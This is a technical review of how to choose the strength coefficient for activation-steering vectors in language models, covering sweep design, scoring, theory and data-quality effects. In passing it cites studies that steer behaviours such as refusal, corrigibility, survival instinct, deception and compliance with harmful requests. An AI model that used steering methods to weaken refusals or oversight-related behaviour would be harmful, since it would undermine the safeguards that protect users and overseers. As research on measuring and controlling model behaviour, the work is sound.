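In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what a steering vector collected near the answer contains. Their examples described situations in which an action is taboo, normal or expected, with those answers always labelled A, B and C in that order. They collected activations just before the model answered, then reassigned the letters and steered with the same vector. It still favoured the old letter, by 3.0 to 4.1 on a log-likelihood scale, compared with 4.6 before the change. Its effect on the intended answer fell to between −1.0 and 2.2. When they instead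 collected activations at the end of the situation, before the answer options appeared, 98.3% of the effect on the letters disappeared.

The problem is at its strongest here because the letters always matched the same answers, whereas Panickssery and colleagues alternate theirs. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning instead. But a vector that mainly selects a letter has no letters to choose between in free text, and a larger coefficient only adds more of the same vector. Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors from the Panickssery method in both formats. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on free text, while the sycophancy vector failed on multiple choice and worked in free text.

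Position also becomes a much less reliable measure of behaviour after steering. Hundia and colleagues ran the steered model's output through the unsteered model and checked whether activations past the midpoint coincided with the target behaviour. On multiple-choice answers, agreement was almost perfect for short-sightedness, corrigibility and hallucination, but close to chance for sycophancy and survival instinct. In free text, the results varied widely across behaviours, models and ways of collecting activations.

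A single vector may not suit every token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trained a system to choose a separate displacement for each token, and the displacements had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294. They were more similar within the prompt tokens and within the generated tokens than between the two groups.

The practical remedy is to run the unsteered model on the intended kind of prompt, record the starting position t at every token that will receive the vector, and add α to each t to get the landing positions. The endpoint should come from activations at the same kind of token in the same kind of example.

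### Inside the range and still unusual

Position uses only one direction out of thousands. We can write any activation as

h = μ₋ + tv + r

where r is everything at right angles to v. Steering changes t and leaves r as it was.

The neutral prompt could also differ from the contrast examples in a second direction, in which both classes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the prompt has a value of 5 there, perhaps because it is computer code and all the contrast examples are conversations, a coefficient of 0.5 brings it to exactly t = 1 but leaves it five standard deviations from the positive examples' mean in the second direction. Vogels and colleagues allow for cases in which no coefficient would bring the activation among the positive examples.

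An activation can have an ordinary value in each direction but an unusual combination of values. Suppose positive examples with a projection of 8 have a value near −1 in the second direction, while those with a projection of 12 have a value near 1. An activation with a projection of 12 and a value of −1 is within one standard deviation of the mean in both directions, yet no example lies near it. Detecting this requires a measure that accounts for how the directions vary together, such as the Mahalanobis distance. An activation past the endpoint has left the contrast range, but an activation before the endpoint may still be one the model wouldn't produce without steering.

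## Sweeping the coefficient and finding where it works best

A researcher has to run a coefficient sweep to find out what the model will write at different coefficients, because where a coefficient puts an activation among the contrast examples isn't enough to predict the text. The coefficient that comes out best depends partly on how the researcher designs the sweep and scores the results.

### Designing the sweep

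The sweep in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the design choices. The goal was to make two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, less sycophantic. One steering vector came from sycophantic and honest answers. The others came from the difference between the model playing a role, such as a skeptic or a judge, and the model acting as its usual assistant. The test questions stated a user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with it. The score was the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer.

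They tested Gemma at 0 and at ±500, ±1,000, ±2,000 and ±5,000, and Qwen at a tenth of those values. The numbers are so large because they rescaled every vector to length 1. The run at 0, like the chemist's plasma with no drug added, gives the baseline score a researcher needs to tell whether steering helped.

Testing negative coefficients shows whether reversing the steering direction reverses the effect. If coefficients of 2 and −2 both lower sycophancy, the likely cause is the disturbance to the model's activations rather than the vector's direction. A vector's name also doesn't reliably indicate which sign will have the intended effect. Kelkar and colleagues' vectors for the scientist and contrarian roles reduced sycophancy at positive coefficients on Gemma but at negative ones on Qwen.

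The levels should extend far enough that the best one has worse levels on both sides. If the largest coefficient tested scores best, the optimum could be there or further out. If 2,000 scores best on this grid and the curve has a single peak, the peak could be anywhere between 1,000 and 5,000, and a second sweep with finer steps would narrow the range. The five levels that ISO requires for checking linearity are a sensible minimum here too, because a curve that rises, flattens and falls is harder to estimate than a line.

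A model that samples its output can answer the same prompt differently at the same coefficient, so each coefficient needs repeated samples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 per coefficient. If half of these showed the behaviour and all were independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points. But completions of the same prompt tend to be similar, so the uncertainty about new prompts is larger. Adding prompts usually reduces this uncertainty more than adding completions per prompt.

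A sweep also needs a control for the size of the push. Kelkar and colleagues drew ten random directions and steered with them at the same length and coefficient as the real vectors. On Gemma at a coefficient of 2,000, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy score by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The vectors for the skeptic, devil's advocate and judge roles lowered it by at least 2.5 standard deviations more than that average. On Qwen at a coefficient of 200, the random vectors lowered the score by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the same three roles lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. Part of the steering effect on Qwen may therefore come from pushing the activations in any direction. A researcher who leaves v unscaled has to give each random vector the length of v for this comparison.

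The target behaviour and the quality of the text need separate scores, because one can rise while the other collapses. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark built on 500 concepts, had a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. They combined the ratings c, i and f with the harmonic mean,

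3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which they set up to punish a poor rating on any one of them. A fluent answer full of the concept that ignores the instruction gets 2, 2 and 0. Its ordinary average is 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0.

The researcher should choose the coefficient on one set of prompts and report its score on another, because picking the highest of several noisy scores makes that coefficient look better than it is. Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths for each concept. If all 14 were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 0.2, the highest score would average about 0.34 above its true value. They avoided this bias by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half. Kelkar and colleagues also split their questions in half, but they repeated the split several times, so 12% to 15% of the test questions in each run had been used to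 choose the coefficient in another run.

The choice of layer can also distort a sweep. Panickssery and colleagues first found the best layer using coefficients of −1 and 1, then tried other coefficients only at that layer. They acknowledge that different layers may need different magnitudes. A layer that works best at a coefficient of 3 could look mediocre at 1, so they would have discarded it before trying 3. Sweeping a few coefficients at each of the most promising layers avoids this.

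### A two-step search

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the coefficient that starts with finding α⋆, the largest coefficient the model can take before its output clearly degenerates. One sign of degeneration is that nearly all the next-token probability falls on a few tokens. Another is that the output hardly depends on the prompt, which they prove must happen eventually as the coefficient grows. A researcher can check for both with little compute by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after a few unrelated prompts.

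The second step is to search between 0 and α⋆ for the coefficient that produces the most target behaviour without degrading the text beyond a set limit. That limit could be a maximum rise in cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

Suppose a sweep gives these made-up scores out of 100:

| Coefficient | Target behaviour | Quality | Harmonic mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
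| 0 | 10 | 95 | 18 |
| 1 | 40 | 93 | 56 |
| 2 | 65 | 88 | 75 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| 4 | 88 | 50 | 64 |
| 6 | 92 | 15 | 26 |

Suppose also that at 6 the model writes much the same thing whatever the prompt. The first step then limits the search to coefficients up to 4, at least until someone tests 5. In the second step, a researcher who requires a quality of at least 90 chooses 1, one who requires 85 chooses 2, and one who requires 70 chooses 3. Someone who ignored quality and skipped the first step would choose 6. All four are correct readings of the same sweep, and the right quality requirement depends on what the text is for, not on how the model behaves.

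Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used a budget of this kind when steering models towards asking particular types of question, such as those about causes or alternatives. A language model judged whether each question was of the intended type and rated its fluency and form out of 5. Morise reported the best type score among coefficients with an average fluency and form rating of at least 4.5 for a Llama model and at least 4.9 for a Gemma model. Because these thresholds differ, the two models' best scores aren't directly comparable.

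The rule searches only from 0 upwards, so a researcher who followed it with Kelkar and colleagues' scientist vector on Qwen would miss the negative coefficients that reduced sycophancy. It also doesn't account for where the contrast examples lie, so the coefficient it selects will be inside the tested range but may be well outside the contrast range.

### Is 1.5 better than 1?

Only studies that use the unscaled difference of means can show whether the best coefficient, as defined here, is above 1. The most direct comparison comes from Vogels and colleagues, who steered six models with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 as baselines for an adaptive method. The score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects. If steering makes the answers worse overall, the score is instead the share of good answers it spoils, written as a negative number. For example, raising the proportion of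 good answers from 60% to 70% corrects a quarter of the 40% that were unwanted, which gives a score of 0.25.

The table gives each model's average over seven sets of questions with one-token answers and three sets with free-text answers.

| Model | One token, α = 1 | One token, α = 1.5 | Free text, α = 1 | Free text, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
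| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

For one-token answers, a coefficient of 1.5 did better on all six models, but only by 0.03 to 0.08, and not on every question set. Of the 42 combinations of model and question set, it did better in 22 and worse in 6, and the two coefficients tied to two decimal places in the other 14. A few large gains account for much of the difference, such as a rise from 0.03 to 0.33 for refusal on Qwen-2.5-7B.

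The advantage disappeared in free text. Coefficients of 1 and 1.5 each did better on three models, and 1 had the higher average because 1.5 did so badly on Llama-3.2-1B. A coefficient of 1 also gave lower perplexity on five of the six models, meaning that a language model assigned the text higher probability.

A one-token answer can't become repetitive or drift off the subject, so a larger coefficient can do less damage. Vogels and colleagues consider larger coefficients generally acceptable for such answers, but warn that in free text the effects of repeated steering can add up until the output collapses.

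Testing only two coefficients can't locate the best one. If the response curve has a single peak and 1.5 works better than 1, the peak must be above 1, but it could be at 1.2 or at 5. If 1 works better than 1.5, the peak is below 1.5 but might still be above 1.

Even if a coefficient of 1.5 performs best, it may still lie within the contrast range. The answers that need correcting come from prompts like those in the negative set, so steering probably moves a typical activation from near the negative mean to near position 1.5. In the earlier example, where the means were four standard deviations apart, position 1.5 is just past the 95th percentile of the positive examples (1.41) but short of the most extreme one (about 1.7). If the means were only two standard deviations apart, the 95th percentile would be 1.82, and 1.5 would be below it.

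### Wider sweeps with unscaled vectors

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested a wider range of coefficients, from −5 to 5. They used the persona-vector method to build an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, with 50 moral dilemmas and instructions to answer either altruistically or selfishly. They then had the steered model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of 100 dollars to give away, it gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 at a coefficient of 3.

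A language model also rated how altruistic the answers sounded, and these ratings rose most between 0 and 3. The text deteriorated at larger coefficients, where the steered model used grandiose language, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and gave reasons that didn't match its choices. Sun and Zhang therefore focused on coefficients between −3 and 3.

This is better evidence of steering beyond the examples than the comparison of 1 with 1.5. In the games, the unsteered model's activations had projections similar to those it had under selfish instructions, which suggests that they start near the negative mean. A coefficient of 3 would then move them to about position 3, past the positive mean by twice the gap between the means. That would be within the 95th percentile of the positive examples only if their standard deviation were more than 1.2 times the gap. Such a wide spread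 is unlikely because Sun and Zhang kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer was rated at least 50 out of 100 and the selfish one below 50. This estimate is rough because Sun and Zhang didn't report the spread of the examples and averaged the examples' activations over whole responses.

Negative coefficients had less consistent effects than positive ones. Coefficients down to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but below −2 its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. A line fitted to the results from 0 to 3 and extended to −3 would predict the wrong direction of change.

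In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including double spacing, narcissism and the persona of Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. On average, the target score rose to a peak at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steeply throughout.

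Results varied widely around the average. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and declined earlier than personas such as a pirate. A minority of behaviours, mostly style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering. For most personas, the score fell across the range as a whole. The sweep had no coefficients between 0 and 1, so it can't show whether any of these personas would have scored higher at 0.5.

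### More examples allow larger coefficients

Bas and Novak also found that the best coefficient is larger when the steering vector comes from more contrast examples. They swept the coefficient from 1 to 10 for each number of examples, but plotted the results only for a vegan persona. With more examples, the text also stayed coherent up to higher coefficients.

Noise in the vector could explain this. In the earlier example, the noisy vector would be about 16.2 units long with 10 texts per class and 8.5 with 250. Both vectors contain about 8 units of the intended direction, and the rest is noise. Suppose the model's text breaks down once the total push exceeds 40 units in any direction. The vector from the smaller set then reaches the limit at a coefficient of about 2.5, where it moves the activation 20 units in the intended direction. The vector from the larger set can move it 38 units in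 that direction before reaching the limit, at a coefficient of about 4.7.

The best coefficient would be higher for the larger set partly because its vector is shorter, so each unit of α adds a smaller push. The larger set would also steer better, because more of the push goes in the intended direction. Bas and Novak's finding that steering improved with more examples fits this account, although real models probably don't tolerate pushes in every direction equally well.

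If the result holds beyond this one persona, a recommended coefficient is of little use unless it comes with the number of examples used to make the vector. A user who copies a coefficient of 5 from a study with hundreds of examples and applies it to a vector made from ten may push about twice as far.

Bas and Novak conclude that simple vector statistics can't be used to choose a coefficient without a sweep. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the average target score of the steered text (r = −0.045). Their conclusion goes further than this test, which compared the separation with average scores and not with the best coefficient for each behaviour.

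### What rescaled vectors can't show

Many of the best-known coefficients are for rescaled vectors, where a coefficient of 1 generally doesn't add the raw mean difference. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for all their behaviours to the same length. If two behaviours had raw vectors of length 5 and 15, for instance, and the common length were 10, a coefficient of 1 would add twice the mean difference for the first and two thirds of it for the second. We therefore can't tell from their coefficients whether the best coefficient for any behaviour goes past that behaviour's positive mean.

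In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the vector has length 1, and the coefficient is a "steering factor" multiplied by the largest projection in a set of test texts. This projection is measured from zero, not from the negative mean. In the earlier example, the most extreme positive example had a projection of about 15.6, so a factor of 1 would add nearly twice the gap of 8 between the means. A factor of 0.5 would equal a coefficient of about 1 on the unscaled vector, so even a best factor below 1 could push activations past the positive mean.

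Kelkar and colleagues used unit-length vectors, and their most effective roles worked best at coefficients of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen. The coefficients differ tenfold because Qwen's activations are smaller at the chosen layer, which doesn't mean that Qwen is ten times easier to steer. Dividing each coefficient by the length of the original difference of means converts it to a multiple of that difference. If that length were 1,000 on Gemma, the best coefficient would be 2.

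Rescaled sweeps can still show how the response changes with the coefficient. Wu and colleagues found that the concept score rose and then fell with the factor in the earlier layers they steered, but rose more or less throughout in the later ones. With every steering method they tested, the model became less likely to follow the instruction as the factor grew. A researcher who looks only at the concept score can therefore find that the best coefficient is in the middle of the range at an early layer but as large as possible at a later one.

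### How far the score decides the answer

Panickssery and colleagues tested the same vectors on multiple-choice questions and free text, and their results show how much can depend on which score is used. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B Chat at coefficients of 0 and 1. The multiple-choice figure is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, and the free-text figure is a GPT-4 rating from 0 to 10.

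| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 0 | Multiple choice, 1 | Free text, 0 | Free text, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

On multiple-choice questions, a coefficient of 0 works best for sycophancy and short-sightedness, so steering looks useless. A coefficient of 1 is clearly better for both in free text, and a larger value might be better still. For refusal, steering helps on multiple choice but makes no difference in free text. Each figure is an average over 50 questions, so small gaps like the one between 0.75 and 0.73 may be due to chance.

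Zero can also be the best coefficient because the model already shows the behaviour, which leaves steering little room to strengthen it. When Llama 2 13B Chat was instructed to refuse every request, the probability of the refusing answer fell from 0.95 without steering to 0.92 with a coefficient of 1.

A judge that ignores text quality will tend to favour large coefficients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues swept unscaled vectors up to a coefficient of 200 and asked a language model whether each text expressed the concept. Their instructions counted any related word, even if the text made no sense, so a string of words like "terror" and "murderous" would count as a success for the concept "evil". The score mostly rose and levelled off, as their theory predicts, so a user relying on it would have had no reason to stop increasing the coefficient.

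The same kind of scoring can also produce a false peak at low coefficients. On Gemma 3 1B, the "evil" score rose early, dipped and then rose again. The judge was counting texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Most of the early peak disappeared after the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that shouldn't count.

Vogels and colleagues' judging instructions for free text took quality into account for some behaviours but not others. For harmful requests, where the aim was to make the model comply, the judge gave no credit for collapsed or repetitive text. A coefficient of 1 scored higher than 1.5 on four of the six models, and on Llama-3.2-1B the score fell from 0.73 at 1 to 0.05 at 1.5. For short-sightedness, the instructions didn't mention quality, and 1.5 did better on three models and worse on one. This pattern is consistent with the idea that counting quality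 lowers the best coefficient, though the behaviours also differ in other ways.

Multiple-choice scores have a different weakness, because a model so damaged that it picks answers at random will agree with the user half the time. Unsteered Qwen agreed 84% of the time in the tests by Kelkar and colleagues, so breaking the model would look like a large reduction in sycophancy. They flagged results that fit this pattern, but didn't use the flag when choosing coefficients. For the pacifist role on Qwen, their procedure gave a coefficient of 500, at which the model's free text consisted of repeated phrases such as "the truth that is the truth".

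Ratings of what a model says can also diverge from what it chooses. Sun and Zhang ran one game in which the model had cost another player 100 dollars and could offer compensation. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings of its answers but increased the amount it offered by only half. In games where the other player had betrayed the model's trust, a larger coefficient on a forgiveness vector made the answers sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and offered only about 30 dollars. A user who wanted the model to send more money would therefore not steer towards forgiveness at all, even though a high coefficient gives the best ratings.

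The choice of score doesn't explain every optimum above 1. The rise from 15 to 55 dollars in the Dictator Game is a change in the model's decisions, and it occurred at a coefficient where Sun and Zhang still considered the text coherent enough to analyse. The gains at 1.5 on one-token answers are small, but they don't depend on a lenient judge either.

This evidence is not enough to show that steering generally works best at coefficients above 1. The sweeps of unscaled vectors all used open models with at most nine billion parameters, and none had all three of closely spaced coefficients between 0 and 2, separate quality scores, and a record of where the contrast examples lay. For one-token answers, the evidence favours trying coefficients somewhat above 1. For free text, the best value may be below 1 or as high as 3, depending on the behaviour and how much quality loss the user will accept.

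## Why the best coefficient can lie past the contrast examples

A coefficient of 1 adds the full average difference between the contrast examples, so if a model behaves best at 1.5 or 3, something must make that difference too small to produce the best behavior. There are several possible causes, and they imply different results at untested coefficients.

### A model simple enough to solve

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Taimeskhanov and colleagues offered the first theory of steering strength for difference-of-means vectors. They analyzed a much simpler model than a real language model, in which each text has a single vector and one matrix converts that vector into scores for the next token. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as capital letters and lower-case letters, and each text contains tokens from only one concept. A token is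 more likely after a text of its own concept than after any other text. They also assumed that the trained model has learned these probabilities exactly.

Under these assumptions, steering has an exact formula. Let p(z) be the unsteered probability of token z after some prompt. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the positive texts minus its average after the negative ones. The steered probability is

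p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and keeps the total at 1. Each unit of α multiplies a token's weight by exp(M(z)), so the tokens that positive texts favour grow at the expense of the rest.

Suppose that a vector for joy gives "happy" an M of 2, "ecstatic" an M of 3 and every other token an M of 0:

| α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
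| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 26% | 7% | 33% |
| 2 | 48% | 35% | 83% |
| 3 | 33% | 66% | 98% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% | 99.9% |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as α grows. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the tokens that are most likely under the steered model, and that average rises with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token has such a peak, except those with the highest M and those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller coefficients than tokens inside it. The peaks also move with the prompt, so one coefficient can't be the best for all prompts. The total probability of the target concept never falls, and follows an S-shaped curve, as in the last column.

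Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In theory, near α = 0, cross-entropy rises by α² times half the variance of M, taken over the tokens the unsteered model would produce. A small coefficient of either sign therefore raises cross-entropy, and doubling it roughly quadruples the increase.

Unlike the simple model, real language models rescale their activations at every layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the user steers every token position in these models, the prompt's contribution vanishes as α grows without limit, and the next-token probabilities come to depend only on the direction of v.

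None of the theorems singles out a coefficient of 1, but the formula shows when 1 is enough. Suppose that there are ten concepts, that a text continues with its own concept 90% of the time, and that the other nine share the remaining 10% equally. The vector comes from joyful and gloomy texts. On a gloomy prompt, a coefficient of 1 raises the probability of a joyful token to exactly 90%, the same as after a joyful text. On a prompt about cooking, the same coefficient raises that probability to only 48%, equal to the probability of a cooking token. This is because the vector suppresses gloom, which the cooking prompt lacks, and does not suppress cooking. Reaching 90% on this prompt takes a coefficient of about 1.5. Even with a perfect vector and a model that follows the formula exactly, the best coefficient here is above 1 because the prompt differs from the negative examples.

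### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models in between. They built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They usually used 500 texts per set and steered a middle layer.

To check the single-token prediction, they tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose and then fell as the coefficient increased, and a few rose throughout. The leading tokens at 200 included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "robot" and "widget" for coding. Vectors made from only ten texts per set gave the same pattern. The predictions about cross-entropy also held up well. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy formed a U around a coefficient of zero and levelled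 off at large coefficients, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve held up less well, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false". Curves for lying were messier than those for joy, and Llama 2 behaved less consistently than the other models. At some coefficients a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated. Some of the dips in the curves came from the judge model's lenient scoring rather than from steering. The fit was worst in early layers, where the tokens that became most likely were often unrelated to the concept.

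The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M eventually become the most likely as the coefficient grows. In the real models, this was true when the researchers steered the last layer, but not generally when they steered a middle one. The layers after the steered one evidently do something the formula omits, so the formula's general shape is better supported than any number calculated from it.

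### When the prompt makes the behaviour unlikely

The formula is easiest to use with two outcomes, the behaviour and its absence. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Steering then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each unit of α:

log-odds after steering = b + αm

where b is the prompt's starting value and m is what the contrast between the two sets is worth.

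Suppose a prompt's odds for the target behaviour are 1 to 99, so b = −4.6, and that m = 3. A coefficient of 1 brings the log-odds to −1.6, a probability of about 17%. A coefficient of 2 brings them to 1.4, or about 80%, and a coefficient of 3 gives nearly 99%. Going from 1 to 2 adds far more probability than going from 0 to 1, although each step adds 3 to the log-odds. A user who wants the behaviour more often than not needs a coefficient above 4.6/3, or about 1.5.

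Two situations produce these numbers. The prompt may discourage the behaviour more than the negative examples did, which corresponds to a starting position short of the negative mean. Or the negative examples may also start at odds of 1 to 99, in which case the positive examples give the behaviour a probability of only 17%. The user is then asking for more of the behaviour than the examples contain, and improving the vector's direction would not change that.

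The same example shows that the α² law is accurate only near a coefficient of zero. If the unsteered 1% is the true frequency of the behaviour, the law gives a rise in cross-entropy of 0.045 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.18 at a coefficient of 2, but the exact values are 0.14 and 1.55. Someone who measured the damage at a small coefficient and used the law to extrapolate would badly underestimate the damage at 2.

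The best evidence for the straight line in log-odds comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements that matched a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and recorded the probability of the matching answer. They varied both the coefficient and the number of example exchanges in the prompt, up to 128. Their model adds the two influences:

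log-odds = b + αm + γNˢ

where N is the number of example exchanges, γ sets how much they count, and s is a power below 1, since each further example counts for less. When they fitted this to some coefficients and predicted the behaviour at others, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98.

If this sum is right, evidence in the prompt should reduce the coefficient required, which the other explanations don't predict. In the worked example, example exchanges that add 1.5 units of log-odds would raise the probability at a coefficient of 1 from 17% to 48%. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the number of exchanges needed to tip the model towards the persona at each coefficient, and their predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97.

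However, the relation is linear only over a limited range of coefficients. On Llama 3.1 8B it held from −3 to 3 on the sets about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 on those about nihilism. Outside these ranges, behaviour no longer changed steadily with the coefficient. A user therefore can't assume that the limit for one behaviour applies to another, even on the same model. On one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The fits also describe averages over many questions, so individual prompts may not follow the line.

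### Diluted examples

Positive examples don't always show the behaviour. Researchers often have a language model write them, and some of the texts may fall flat. Suppose that only 40% of the positive set really shows the behaviour, while the other 60% resembles the negative set. The positive mean then lies 40% of the way from the negative mean to the mean of the genuine examples, and

v = 0.4 × (the genuine difference)

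The vector points in the right direction but is only 40% as long as it should be, so adding the full difference takes a coefficient of 1/0.4 = 2.5. In general, if a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones show the behaviour, the vector has p − q times its proper length. Swapped labels shorten the vector more than useless texts do. With 20% of the pairs swapped, p − q is 0.6 and the coefficient needed is about 1.7, rising to 5 with 40% swapped.

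*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a single class. If a share π of the texts comes from the intended source and the rest are off by some average amount, the class mean is off by 1 − π times that amount, an error that filtering the examples can reduce. Dilution occurs when the poor positive texts are off in the direction of the negative mean. If they are off in another direction, for example because they are all about cooking, the vector turns as well as shrinking.

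Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this by corrupting some of the 800 pairs they had for each of six behaviours. They either replaced pairs with random characters or swapped their labels, and kept the coefficient that worked best for the clean vector. Random text shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. Swapped labels shortened it much more and turned it even less. Steering still mostly worked with up to 20% of the labels swapped, but deteriorated beyond that. From the geometry, the researchers infer that this kind of corruption would have almost no effect on a user who could retune the vector's length, which agrees with the dilution account.

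Replacing examples with ones for another behaviour gave a different result. The vector turned towards that other behaviour, and steering induced some of it. A larger coefficient doesn't fix this, because it amplifies the other behaviour too.

A user can check for dilution without steering by plotting the positions of the individual positive examples. In the 40% case, 60% of them would cluster around 0 and the rest around 2.5. Their average is 1, although hardly any examples lie there. A coefficient of 2.5 goes well past the positive mean, but it moves an activation from the negative mean to the middle of the genuine examples, which is inside the contrast range.

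A short vector can also come from examples that are all genuine but disagree. If the differences within pairs have equal length and an average cosine similarity of 1/16 with each other, the mean of many of them is only a quarter as long as each one. Multiplying the mean by 4 restores the length but not the components that cancelled, because few pairs differ in the mean's direction. Braun found that steering was less reliable for behaviours whose pairs disagreed like this. A large coefficient may therefore make sense for one short vector but not for another of the same length.

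### One layer standing in for many

Text that shows a behaviour produces different activations from text that doesn't, at every layer and at many tokens. Steering usually changes only one layer, so that change may have to be larger to make up for the layers left unchanged.

The argument so far is incomplete. The later layers compute everything from the activations at the steered layer, so if steering gave every token there the activation it would have in a positive text, the later layers would produce the remaining differences without further steering. A shortfall can arise only if the user leaves some tokens unsteered, or if the same αv is the wrong change for some of them. Both are common. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, add the vector only after the user's prompt, so the generated tokens still draw information from unsteered prompt tokens. If 40% of the behaviour's usual effect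 came through those prompt tokens and the effects added up, the steered tokens would need a coefficient of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Researchers can test whether a missing contribution from other layers is the main problem by steering more layers. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which translates changes in a model's weights into steering vectors, compared steering one layer with steering all of them. Steering all layers raised the average rate at which answers followed the intended behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% on a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral 7B. If that were the main problem, all three models should have improved clearly. These vectors don't come from contrast examples, so the evidence is indirect.

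Steering at a single layer doesn't always require a coefficient above 1. *PERSONA* (2026) applied ten personality vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at a fixed coefficient of 1, trying five layers one at a time. At layer 20, the best of the five, the answers averaged 71 out of 100 for the intended trait. A larger coefficient might have scored higher, but 1 was strong enough to matter at a well-chosen layer.

We know more about what happens to the vector in later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve reasoning and found that a shift made at an early layer had become nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own steering vectors by the time it reached them. Steering at different layers still gave similar performance, which suggests that the early shift didn't need to reproduce the later layers' vectors to work.

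*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment on word tasks that added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed from it. In all fourteen cases, seven on a Qwen model and seven on a Llama model, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 or 18 to 25. The effect therefore depended on the original vector still being present. A vector added at a single layer seems to pass through later layers largely unchanged, without producing the full pattern of differences that a positive text would.

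Steering every layer by its own unscaled mean difference brings the opposite problem. Suppose the natural difference grows from 1 to 2 to 3 units over three layers. The difference at the third layer already includes what the first two contributed, so if the layers carry each added vector forward unchanged, adding all three gives 6 units instead of the natural 3. A coefficient of 1 at every layer is therefore not comparable with a coefficient of 1 at one layer. One remedy is to compute each layer's vector after steering the layers below it.

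### Later layers that damp the change

Later layers may also undo part of the change that steering makes. If they removed 40% of it, the coefficient would have to be about 1.7 to leave the full difference in place. A researcher can check for this by measuring how far steering has moved the activations at a later layer and comparing that with the gap between the contrast examples at the same layer.

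There is good evidence that some small changes to a network's activations barely affect its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations from those of one prompt to those of another. The output stayed almost the same for much of the way, then changed abruptly at a boundary. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and later in training.

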